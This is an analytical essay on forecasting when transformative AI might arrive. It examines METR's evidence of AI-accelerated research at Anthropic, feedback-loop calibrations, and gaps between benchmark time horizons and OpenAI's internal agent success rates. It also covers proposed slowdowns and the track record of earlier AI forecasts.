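But a twelvefold gain in people's productivity and a twofold gain in progress could both be true, because research also needs computation for experiments. Experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing an AI model. They use an input's share of the cost to measure how much it contributes, so multiplying people's work by 12 multiplies research effort by 12 to the power of one third, or about 2.3. The estimate is old and the method was designed for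 small changes, but the calculation shows why sincere reports of huge productivity gains don't imply equally large gains in progress.

Outsiders can't check most of this because of the redactions. Anthropic told METR that the redacted evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

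Anthropic's earlier reports are a reason to read that one carefully. In May, METR found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger precautions once AI lets the company make two years of progress in one.

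### Is it the AI or the money?

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, reads METR's evidence differently. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, he separates weak recursion, where a technology is an important input to making more of it, from strong recursion, where it plans and builds its successor by itself. Smiths using iron tools to make iron and railways carrying the rails for more railways are examples of weak recursion. He thinks METR has good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and almost none of strong recursion. METR's own account supports him. METR reports that human researchers still do the most important parts of training with AI as an assistant, although it saw signs that AI might soon contribute more by itself.

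Ball also argues that METR ruled out only one kind of computation. Anthropic's AI systems write code, design experiments and generate data using inference computation, which is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Every leading company has enormously increased its inference computation since 2024. Other sceptics he mentions observed that Anthropic's spending on computation seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

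This is consistent with METR's 80%, because AI can do the work while money determines how much gets done. But it changes the forecast. If better models drive the acceleration, each new model should speed up the next even on a fixed budget, whereas acceleration that comes from a company affording more AI workers will fade when the budget stops growing.

OpenAI's figures suggest that much of the recent change is in quantity. In July 2026, it reported that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Even if that share started at 0.1%, it has reached 10% and can grow at most tenfold more before it hits 100%. After that, the computation going to coding agents can grow only as fast as OpenAI's total research computation.

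Companies could help settle the question by publishing figures they already have. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies record how researchers spend their time, how computation is divided between uses, and how much of the research budget goes to machines instead of people. Benchmarks can't supply this information, because most test programming rather than the choice of what to study.

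### When research feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop must be to keep accelerating with no extra people or chips. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. For each link in this chain they use an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

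(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1. For the last link, Epoch AI's data imply that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the ECI. For the middle link, each additional ECI point must then raise research productivity by more than about 15% (1/6.5).

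They put the actual figure at about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, nobody had convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers had by then reported a fourfold gain. Compounding 9% per point over 16 points gives a factor of about four.

Research feedback can amplify other improvements even when it is too weak to sustain growth by itself. At 9% per point, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to be self-sustaining. An outside improvement of 1 unit then produces a further 0.6, which produces 0.36, and so on, for a total approaching 2.5. Feedback can therefore more than double the eventual effect of new chips and staff. At 0.9 of the required strength, it would multiply that effect by 10. An outside observer could have trouble distinguishing a loop that is approaching the threshold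 from one that has crossed it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that feedback has become self-sustaining.

The calibration is sensitive to its inputs. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, and the loop, at 9%, already exceeds it. The fourfold gain, however, is what people reported about their own work. If that work makes up only a third of research effort, total effort rose by a factor of 1.6, or 3% per point. These figures put the loop's strength anywhere from about a fifth of the threshold to somewhat above it. Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop has been getting stronger, since better models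 help with more of the research.

A loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each cost 1 unit, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost from 2 to 1.1. Making it a thousand times cheaper cuts the total only to about 1, so AI can never more than halve it. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with tasks where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as making existing code run faster, and least with choosing new designs.

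In 2025, Erdil expected bottlenecks of this kind. He gave only about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. METR saw no convincing sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data would take effect at Anthropic within 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Zvi reports that some well-informed forecasters had expected much less by this point. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. A doubling is evidence for an earlier date than such forecasters had in mind, but it is far short of the tenfold speed-up that Erdil doubted.

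AI's help with AI research brings the date of transformative AI nearer, but a forecaster should count it only once. A doubling time fitted to models released in 2026 already includes some of the help that AI gave in building them. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, so halving the four-month doubling time because of METR's finding would count part of the acceleration twice. A forecaster can instead fit the trend to models from before October 2025 and then apply the speed-up, or use the recent trend and add only the acceleration she expects from now on.

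### A change of paradigm

All the figures so far describe one way of building AI: large neural networks that learn from text and then practise on tasks. Some researchers think this approach won't lead to transformative AI however much companies spend. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that a system trained to predict text doesn't acquire the model of the physical world that it would need to plan as people and animals do. Cunningham and colleagues allow that automated researchers may get very good at improving benchmark scores but fail to find the breakthrough that would let models learn efficiently in new surroundings.

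If these doubts are right, the trend in test scores could continue for years and the expected date of transformative AI would still move back, because transformative AI would require a new idea, and it is hard to say how long that would take to find. A new idea could also bring the date forward. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow system optimising for benchmarks might itself discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps learning after its release.

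Past changes of method mostly made trends steeper. Before 2010, the computation used to train notable AI systems doubled about every 20 months, roughly in step with improvements in chips. Once deep learning took over, it doubled about every six months. An extrapolation from the decades before 2010 would have been too low by a factor of more than a thousand within ten years. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, changed the trend much less, and the straight line that Ho and colleagues fitted to earlier models was only slightly too low. These examples leave out the many methods that researchers tried without success, which didn't affect the trend.

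By a rough count, AI has had one major change of method about every five years: deep learning in 2012, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) in 2017 and reasoning in 2024. If such changes come at random at that rate, there is about a 67% chance that two years will pass without one, and a 14% chance that ten years will. A different list would give different numbers, but anyone who extrapolates ten years ahead should assume that the method will change. Research feedback might also make changes more frequent, in which case even two years would be long enough for one.

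### Deliberate slowdown

People can also decide to slow AI progress. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to the Indian Express, while NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed. Anthropic had said in June that it would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to Tom's Hardware, it argued that a halt by one company would only change who was in the lead.

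A call to slow down is weak evidence that anybody will. METR found that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before, over a period that includes the weeks after Amodei's essay as well as those before it. An enforced agreement between the leading companies would certainly delay transformative AI, though perhaps by less time than the agreement lasted. If the companies stopped training new models for a year but kept buying chips at recent rates, they would have 3.3 times as much computing power when they started again, and could quickly make up some of the lost progress. Limits on the chips themselves would cause a longer delay. A pause of a few weeks at one company hardly affects the date, unless it leads to something more lasting.

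The Lucas critique applies most directly when the trend itself provokes the reaction. Amodei wanted to slow down because progress was fast and speeding up. Governments and companies have more reason to intervene as AI gets closer to transforming the world, so the last few doublings before that threshold are the most exposed to a slowdown. The data behind the trend contain almost no information about how people will behave at that point. A published forecast can also change their behaviour. If governments restrict training in response to a forecast of transformative AI by 2028, the restrictions could delay it past that date.

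Some forecasters now give dates "assuming no slowdown" so that they can forecast the technology without also predicting politics. This is reasonable as long as readers notice the condition, but anyone planning for what will actually happen needs to account for politics too. Suppose a forecast gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2029 if nobody slows down. If there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, and only a 10% chance of meeting the date in that case, the overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%.

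## Testing whether test scores will keep their meaning

If nobody slows AI development and the trend holds, METR's time horizon will reach one working year on schedule. Step 3 assumes that a system with that score could also do a year of someone's actual work. No one can yet check this for a one-year horizon, but in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how often their AI systems finish the tasks their own staff give them. The systems finish far fewer of these tasks than you would expect from their benchmark scores. The effect on the forecast date depends on whether this gap between tests and work is staying the same size or growing.

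### How a score drifts away from the work

Benchmark designers choose tasks that a computer can mark, because they have to mark hundreds of attempts for every new model. But as Lee points out, tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, the goal may change during a project, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good.

A test that covers only the checkable part of a job can track performance on the whole job for years and then stop. Suppose a job needs working code, which a computer can check, and a sensible decision about what to build, which it can't. A system that gets the code right 50% of the time and the decision right 60% of the time does the whole job 30% of the time, if the two are independent. If it improves to 95% on code but no further on decisions, it does the job 57% of the time. Even perfect code would then add only three points, although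 the system's scores on longer coding tests could keep rising. A forecaster who had seen the early coding gains improve performance on the whole job would wrongly expect later gains to do the same.

Training widens the difference between the two parts. Any task that a computer can mark can also be used for reinforcement learning. Newsroom America notes that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, and that companies find it harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), calls this teaching to the test. Even without cheating, a company that trains hardest on what it can measure makes the benchmark tasks less typical of work in general.

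Scores also become less informative as models approach the top of a test. In March 2026 METR reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of its tasks. Fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. If horizons double every four months, a 20% reduction equals less than six weeks of progress, so this mistake was minor. But an error that affects only the newest models changes the slope of the trend as well as its level.

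Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* that no existing measure supports claims about how fast AI is improving. Such claims need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing by how much, so its scores can overstate or understate the improvement. For example, a system that could make major scientific discoveries in 2% of its attempts would look hopeless on a chart of success rates but might still transform the world.

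### METR's tasks and real tasks

When METR published its first time horizons in 2025, it said that AI systems couldn't yet reliably do even fairly simple computer work, such as a remote assistant's job, and that the link between rising capability and real-world impact was unclear. Kwa and colleagues listed five systematic differences between their test tasks and real ones.

- A computer can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks are and how much judgment they need.
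- The AI never has to cooperate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The surroundings mostly stay the same unless the AI changes them.

They then divided these differences into 16 "messiness factors", such as whether a mistake is irreversible, and scored every task that takes a person a minute or longer. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Nathan Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result, because these tasks are the most like a software engineer's job (*Against the METR graph*).

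Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones but were improving at about the same rate on both. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the gap between test scores and performance at real work is staying the same. Even the messy tasks were scored by computer, and the study dates from March 2025, so it can't show whether later training changed the gap.

METR says that AI agents score substantially lower when a person judges their work as a whole than when automatic checks grade it. In March 2026, METR also reported that many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bugs in open-source software, aren't good enough for the projects to merge.

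Witkin has more serious complaints about the human times. METR recruited the engineers who supplied most of them mainly through its staff's professional contacts. The 2025 study used 286 of these engineers' successful attempts on 97 tasks, about three per task. METR paid them by the hour, so slow workers earned more, but by Witkin's own account it also paid bonuses for speed. On a task that took people four hours on average, an engineer paid $75 an hour would earn $75 for an extra hour of work and a $300 bonus for being the fastest.

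If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too. The doubling time stays the same, and the forecast date shifts by one doubling time. The error is worse if only the long tasks have inflated times, because the trend then looks steeper than it is. The same reasoning applies to Witkin's point about contamination. Roughly a third of the tasks in the collection METR drew on most have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Memorised answers raise the scores, but they steepen the trend only if newer models have memorised more of them. METR has since revised its tasks, so Witkin's counts describe the 2025 version.

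### What a 50% success rate is worth

Marcus mainly objects to the 50% bar. He grants that Claude Mythos Preview is very good at coding, but argues that a system that fails half the time is unreliable, and that reliability has been the main weakness of this kind of AI. A higher bar gives a much shorter horizon. By METR's method, Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, and its 99% horizon would be under ten minutes if the odds of success fall in proportion to task length. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

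The right bar depends on how people use the system. If a project has ten stages and nobody checks the work between them, a system that succeeds at each stage 50% of the time finishes the project about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per stage it finishes 11% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 90% of the time. But if somebody can easily tell good work from bad, three independent attempts at a 50% success rate will produce at least one good result 87.5% of the time. A commenter on Marcus's essay similarly argues that a 50% failure rate is no great problem for a developer who reviews the output and keeps what works, but is a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers.

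A forecaster should therefore choose the success rate that fits her definition of transformative AI. A 50% success rate on each piece of a research project is far too low if the definition requires AI to run projects unsupervised, but it may be enough to speed up human researchers a great deal if they keep checking the work.

### What agents do inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* described how the company's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. OpenAI used another AI system to sort records of this work by how long a person would have needed and whether the agent succeeded, and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but someone had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

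OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, estimates how often agents succeeded on their own. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) notes that OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. If researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more of it, the success rate will rise even if the model stays the same, but if they come to trust agents with harder tasks, the rate will understate the agents' improvement.

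The agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The lowest rate is for programming, which METR's benchmark mostly tests, so poor judgment about what to do can't fully explain the gap. But some kinds of work may have involved longer tasks than others.

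METR has also found poor judgment in models. According to Newsroom America's account of the November report by Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster can't project a trend from a result of zero, and Erdil had the same difficulty with abilities that present systems barely have.

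OpenAI's researchers describe a similar weakness, which may be starting to lessen. According to Infobae, they said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September. Some researchers said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

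METR has also tried measuring research in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model fastest. The volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, and that most of those hours went on ideas that failed.

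Six AI models then started from an already highly tuned version, and each could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the longest expenditure horizon was $3,300. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, so the best model matched about three days of human work on a real project. METR calls the human cost very uncertain, and the result comes from a single project where people had already found the easy improvements.

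### More code than progress

Measures of output can lose their meaning too. By October, the typical OpenAI researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, 11 times as much as in May. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours* reports that the amount of code shipped per contributor was several times its level before 2025. But OpenAI's models haven't been improving several times as fast. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives OpenAI's estimate of its progress since August 2025 as 16.4 points a year on the ECI, only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024.

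The two estimates cover different periods, and models come out months after the research behind them, so agents' work in October may not show up in released models until 2027. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to treat the amount of code as a measure of progress. Anthropic's figures are similar, with eight times as much merged code and capabilities advancing about twice as fast. OpenAI says that the amount of code is easy to count but hard to interpret. It also expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main bottleneck.

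A forecaster who measured AI's contribution by code per engineer would therefore overestimate research feedback several times over. The number of improvements that reach a finished model would be a better measure, but it takes longer to collect.

### Naam's gap of 33 times

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam compares these internal figures with benchmark trends. He estimates that the 80% time horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes for OpenAI. For Google, he estimates about nine minutes, based on a similar chart that the company released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Benchmark trends imply horizons of nearly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and a little over six hours for Google (41 times as long). The AI 2027 scenario, a well-known 2025 forecast of very fast progress, overestimates the time horizon on real tasks by more than 100 times.

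Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for tasks that failed because a researcher gave an ambiguous or impossible instruction, or because a tool broke. Such an adjustment can make a large difference. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a system would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a quarter were impossible, no system could reach 80% at any task length. Without the adjustment, OpenAI's horizon would be shorter and the gap would be more than 33 times.

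Naam also estimates the benchmark side of his comparison. METR hasn't measured these models' time horizons, so he converts their ECI scores into time horizons by counting every five points as one doubling. If that conversion is off by five points for a new model, the gap is half or twice as large as he thinks.

A bigger problem is that the two sides may be timing people with different levels of expertise. METR times skilled people who are new to a problem, and Naam reports METR's estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's times are for experts, a 16-minute task there might take the people METR times up to 160 minutes, and the gap would shrink from 33 times to as little as 3.3. Naam replies that a factor of ten is still much less than 33. That is true, but the difference in expertise could still explain most of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

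This objection helps METR's reputation more than it supports a forecast that transformative AI will arrive soon. If transformative AI must do work that takes an expert a year, and experts are ten times as fast as METR's newcomers, then METR would count that work as ten years. A forecaster can use either expert time or newcomer time, as long as she uses the same one for the starting value and the threshold.

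### A fixed gap or a slower slope

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on benchmarks and on real work both double every four months, the horizon on real work reaches any given length about 20 months after the benchmark horizon does. If the horizon on real work also grows more slowly, the delay increases with each further doubling. The table gives the wait from November 2026 until a horizon of 2,000 hours. Its last row uses an estimate based on OpenAI's success rates, which is explained below.

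| Measure | Horizon at the start | Doublings needed | Four months each | Eight months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trend, 80% success | 8.8 hours | 8 | 2.6 years | 5.2 years |
| Real work, 80% success | 16 minutes | 13 | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |
| Real work, 50% success | 2.2 hours | 10 | 3.3 years | 6.5 years |

At an 80% success rate, a forecaster who trusts the benchmark expects AI to finish year-long projects in mid-2029. A fixed gap moves the date to early 2031, and a slope half as steep moves it to mid-2035. Of that six-year difference, the widely noticed gap accounts for less than two years and the slope for more than four.

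Naam believes the slope is shallower, because OpenAI's 80% horizon fell further behind the METR trend between June and October. Google has published figures for only one period, so we can't use them to estimate the slope.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. In October its agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%). At those success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. One can estimate the 50% and 80% horizons for each month by drawing METR's curve through that month's success rates on the two groups of tasks, taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the groups' typical lengths.

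| Month in 2026 | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark trend. At its observed growth rate, the 80% horizon would take 19 months to double and 20 years to reach 2,000 hours. The same data thus support a nearly fixed gap from the benchmark trend at 50% success but much slower growth at 80%.

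However, the 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the data. These two groups contain only tasks longer than two hours, so the 16-minute estimate requires extending the curve far below that length. If the agents had succeeded at 32% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and it would have doubled in about six months. Doing worse on long tasks lengthens this horizon because it makes the curve steeper, and a steeper curve implies better results on short tasks. OpenAI's charts cover several lengths of task, so Naam had more evidence than these two rates. His conclusion still depends on how well anyone can measure success on short tasks, where impossible instructions and broken tools hide progress the most.

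### Whether real work catches up

People who expect short timelines reply that benchmark scores improve before real use does, because a company first builds a model that can do a task under ideal conditions, and the tools and habits that make it useful at work come later. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement programmers noticed during 2025 came from harnesses, the software that lets a model read files, run programs and keep track of a long job, rather than from better models. Better harnesses can raise performance at work even if scores on an existing benchmark barely change.

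At the start of 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August that researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices, and by October $2,400 worth. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements. In a small survey that Infobae reports, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. Those answers would be surprising if agents were good only for 16-minute jobs. Researchers can run several agents at once, check the results and discard the failures, so agents can be very valuable even when they succeed much less than 80% of the time.

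Marcus also attributes much of the recent progress to tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify an answer, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He suspects that these methods work best in coding and mathematics, where answers can be checked formally, and may reach their limits on less formal problems. If he is right, better tools will close the gap for programming but not elsewhere.

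For the gap to close by mid-2029, when the benchmark trend reaches 2,000 hours, the 80% horizon on real work would have to double about every ten or eleven weeks. In OpenAI's figures, the 50% horizon has been doubling only every five months, and the 80% horizon more slowly, so the evidence so far favours a stable or widening gap. But the figures cover only seven months, and a major new harness could change the trend.

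### Data that would settle the question

The simplest test would be to give every new model the same set of real tasks. OpenAI could use all the tasks its researchers gave to agents in March 2026, including those the agents failed. Changes in what researchers hand over would then not affect the trend. Running each model with both the old harness and the newest one would show how much of any improvement comes from better tools.

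The same models would also have to take METR's tests, so that nobody had to estimate their horizons from ECI scores. Both sets of tasks need completion times from the same kinds of people, ideally both experts and newcomers for every task. The people who would use the work should judge it, because automatic checks are part of what is in question. The set should include plenty of tasks that take people under an hour, since those determine the 80% horizon.

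If benchmark horizons double every four months and real ones every eight, the gap between them doubles every eight months, from 33 times in November 2026 to 66 in July 2027 and 132 in March 2028. A fixed gap would stay at 33. A widening gap would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in one year. A forecaster could detect that if each measurement were accurate to within a factor of about 1.5, but METR's recent intervals have been wider. With measurements as rough as today's, a forecaster may have to wait two years, by which time, on the benchmark trend, AI would have an 80% success rate on projects that take a person about three months. A second chart from Google would help sooner, because it would give the first evidence from another company about how fast AI is improving at real work.

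## Checking the method against forecasts that have come due

A forecaster who can't wait two years for better data can look at how earlier AI forecasts turned out. Since 2021, many people have published predictions with dates and probabilities. Enough of those dates have passed to show the size and direction of the errors.

An error's size means little until we know its cause. In a measurement error, the forecaster started from an outdated figure or misjudged how fast things were moving, and better data would have fixed the forecast. In other cases she had the present right, but the future stopped resembling it. Only this second kind of error shows how risky it is to extrapolate from good measurements. Both kinds have already come up. Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress from an image test that didn't resemble the frontier, and the S-curve forecasters saw a ceiling in data too noisy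 to show one.

### The MATH and MMLU contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose Berkeley research group had created the MATH benchmark, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition math problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

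The forecasters predicted that AI would score 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports actual scores of 50.3% and about 68%, both in the far tails of the forecast distributions. The forecasters hadn't expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025. Progress was also somewhat faster than they predicted on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on a test of robustness.

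The 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model trained further on mathematical text, which its developers announced on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high.

The forecasters had the starting score on MATH right but didn't foresee how quickly a new method could raise it, so their mistake was to assume that the future would resemble the past. A commenter noted that hardly anyone had attempted MATH by 2021, and that scores on another benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. The MMLU miss is less clear-cut, because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. One of them, Eli Lifland, guessed that without the limit, his 90% interval would have had a 40% chance of including the MMLU result. He didn't think removing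 the limit would have saved his MATH forecast.

Some forecasters did much better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly again, this time partly because of a measurement error. Their July 2022 median for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had worked out that combining two existing advances would already give about 74%.

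Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. Most of the improvements he had listed happened, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. The contest's rules didn't allow models to run code. Soon after it closed, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH when it could run code, so a forecaster could have predicted the official score correctly and still underestimated what people could do with the model.

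### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

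| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did, so their errors about AI didn't come from general pessimism about technology. At least part of the error on the MATH benchmark again came from failing to foresee Minerva. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the score would be above 55% in 2024, and it passed that level in 2023.

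Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that just extended the current trend. This favours trend models, although many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't occur, and such a formula tends to do well on both.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel of experts and superforecasters has continued to underestimate benchmark progress. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Much of this apparent leap comes from how progress was measured. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had solved three between them.

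In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, though Naam gives 4 hours for the same model.

The experts' two median forecasts imply that the trend would slow sharply as soon as 2026 ended. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only one and a quarter more doublings, but the median expert didn't expect 8 hours until 2030, which implies a doubling time of more than two years. The medians come from separate questions and may not describe any one person's view, but a forecaster who held both would have to explain the slowdown.

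### When forecasters knew the trend

Forecasters did better in a survey of 421 people on AI progress during 2025. Most were junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
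| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On a logarithmic scale, about half of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure, and the other half came from revenue growing faster than forecast. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the combined figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast amounted to growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct start. Revenue actually grew by a factor of almost 4.8.

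Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Some had reasoned that benchmark scores usually rise quickly once they leave the bottom of the S-curve, but this benchmark didn't resemble the others closely enough for that pattern to hold. When Epoch AI pooled its results from many models, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of them. For the median forecast to be right, a single model would have had to solve more problems than all of those models combined.

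Underestimates are still more common. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found them in benchmark forecasts from a Metaculus tournament with prize money. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well.

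When progress exceeds most people's expectations, the most optimistic people look most accurate, whatever their reasons. The ranking therefore doesn't show that company leaders are the best forecasters, and a year of slower progress could reverse it.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, makes many checkable predictions. It describes AI taking over coding and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first part of the scenario with what happened.

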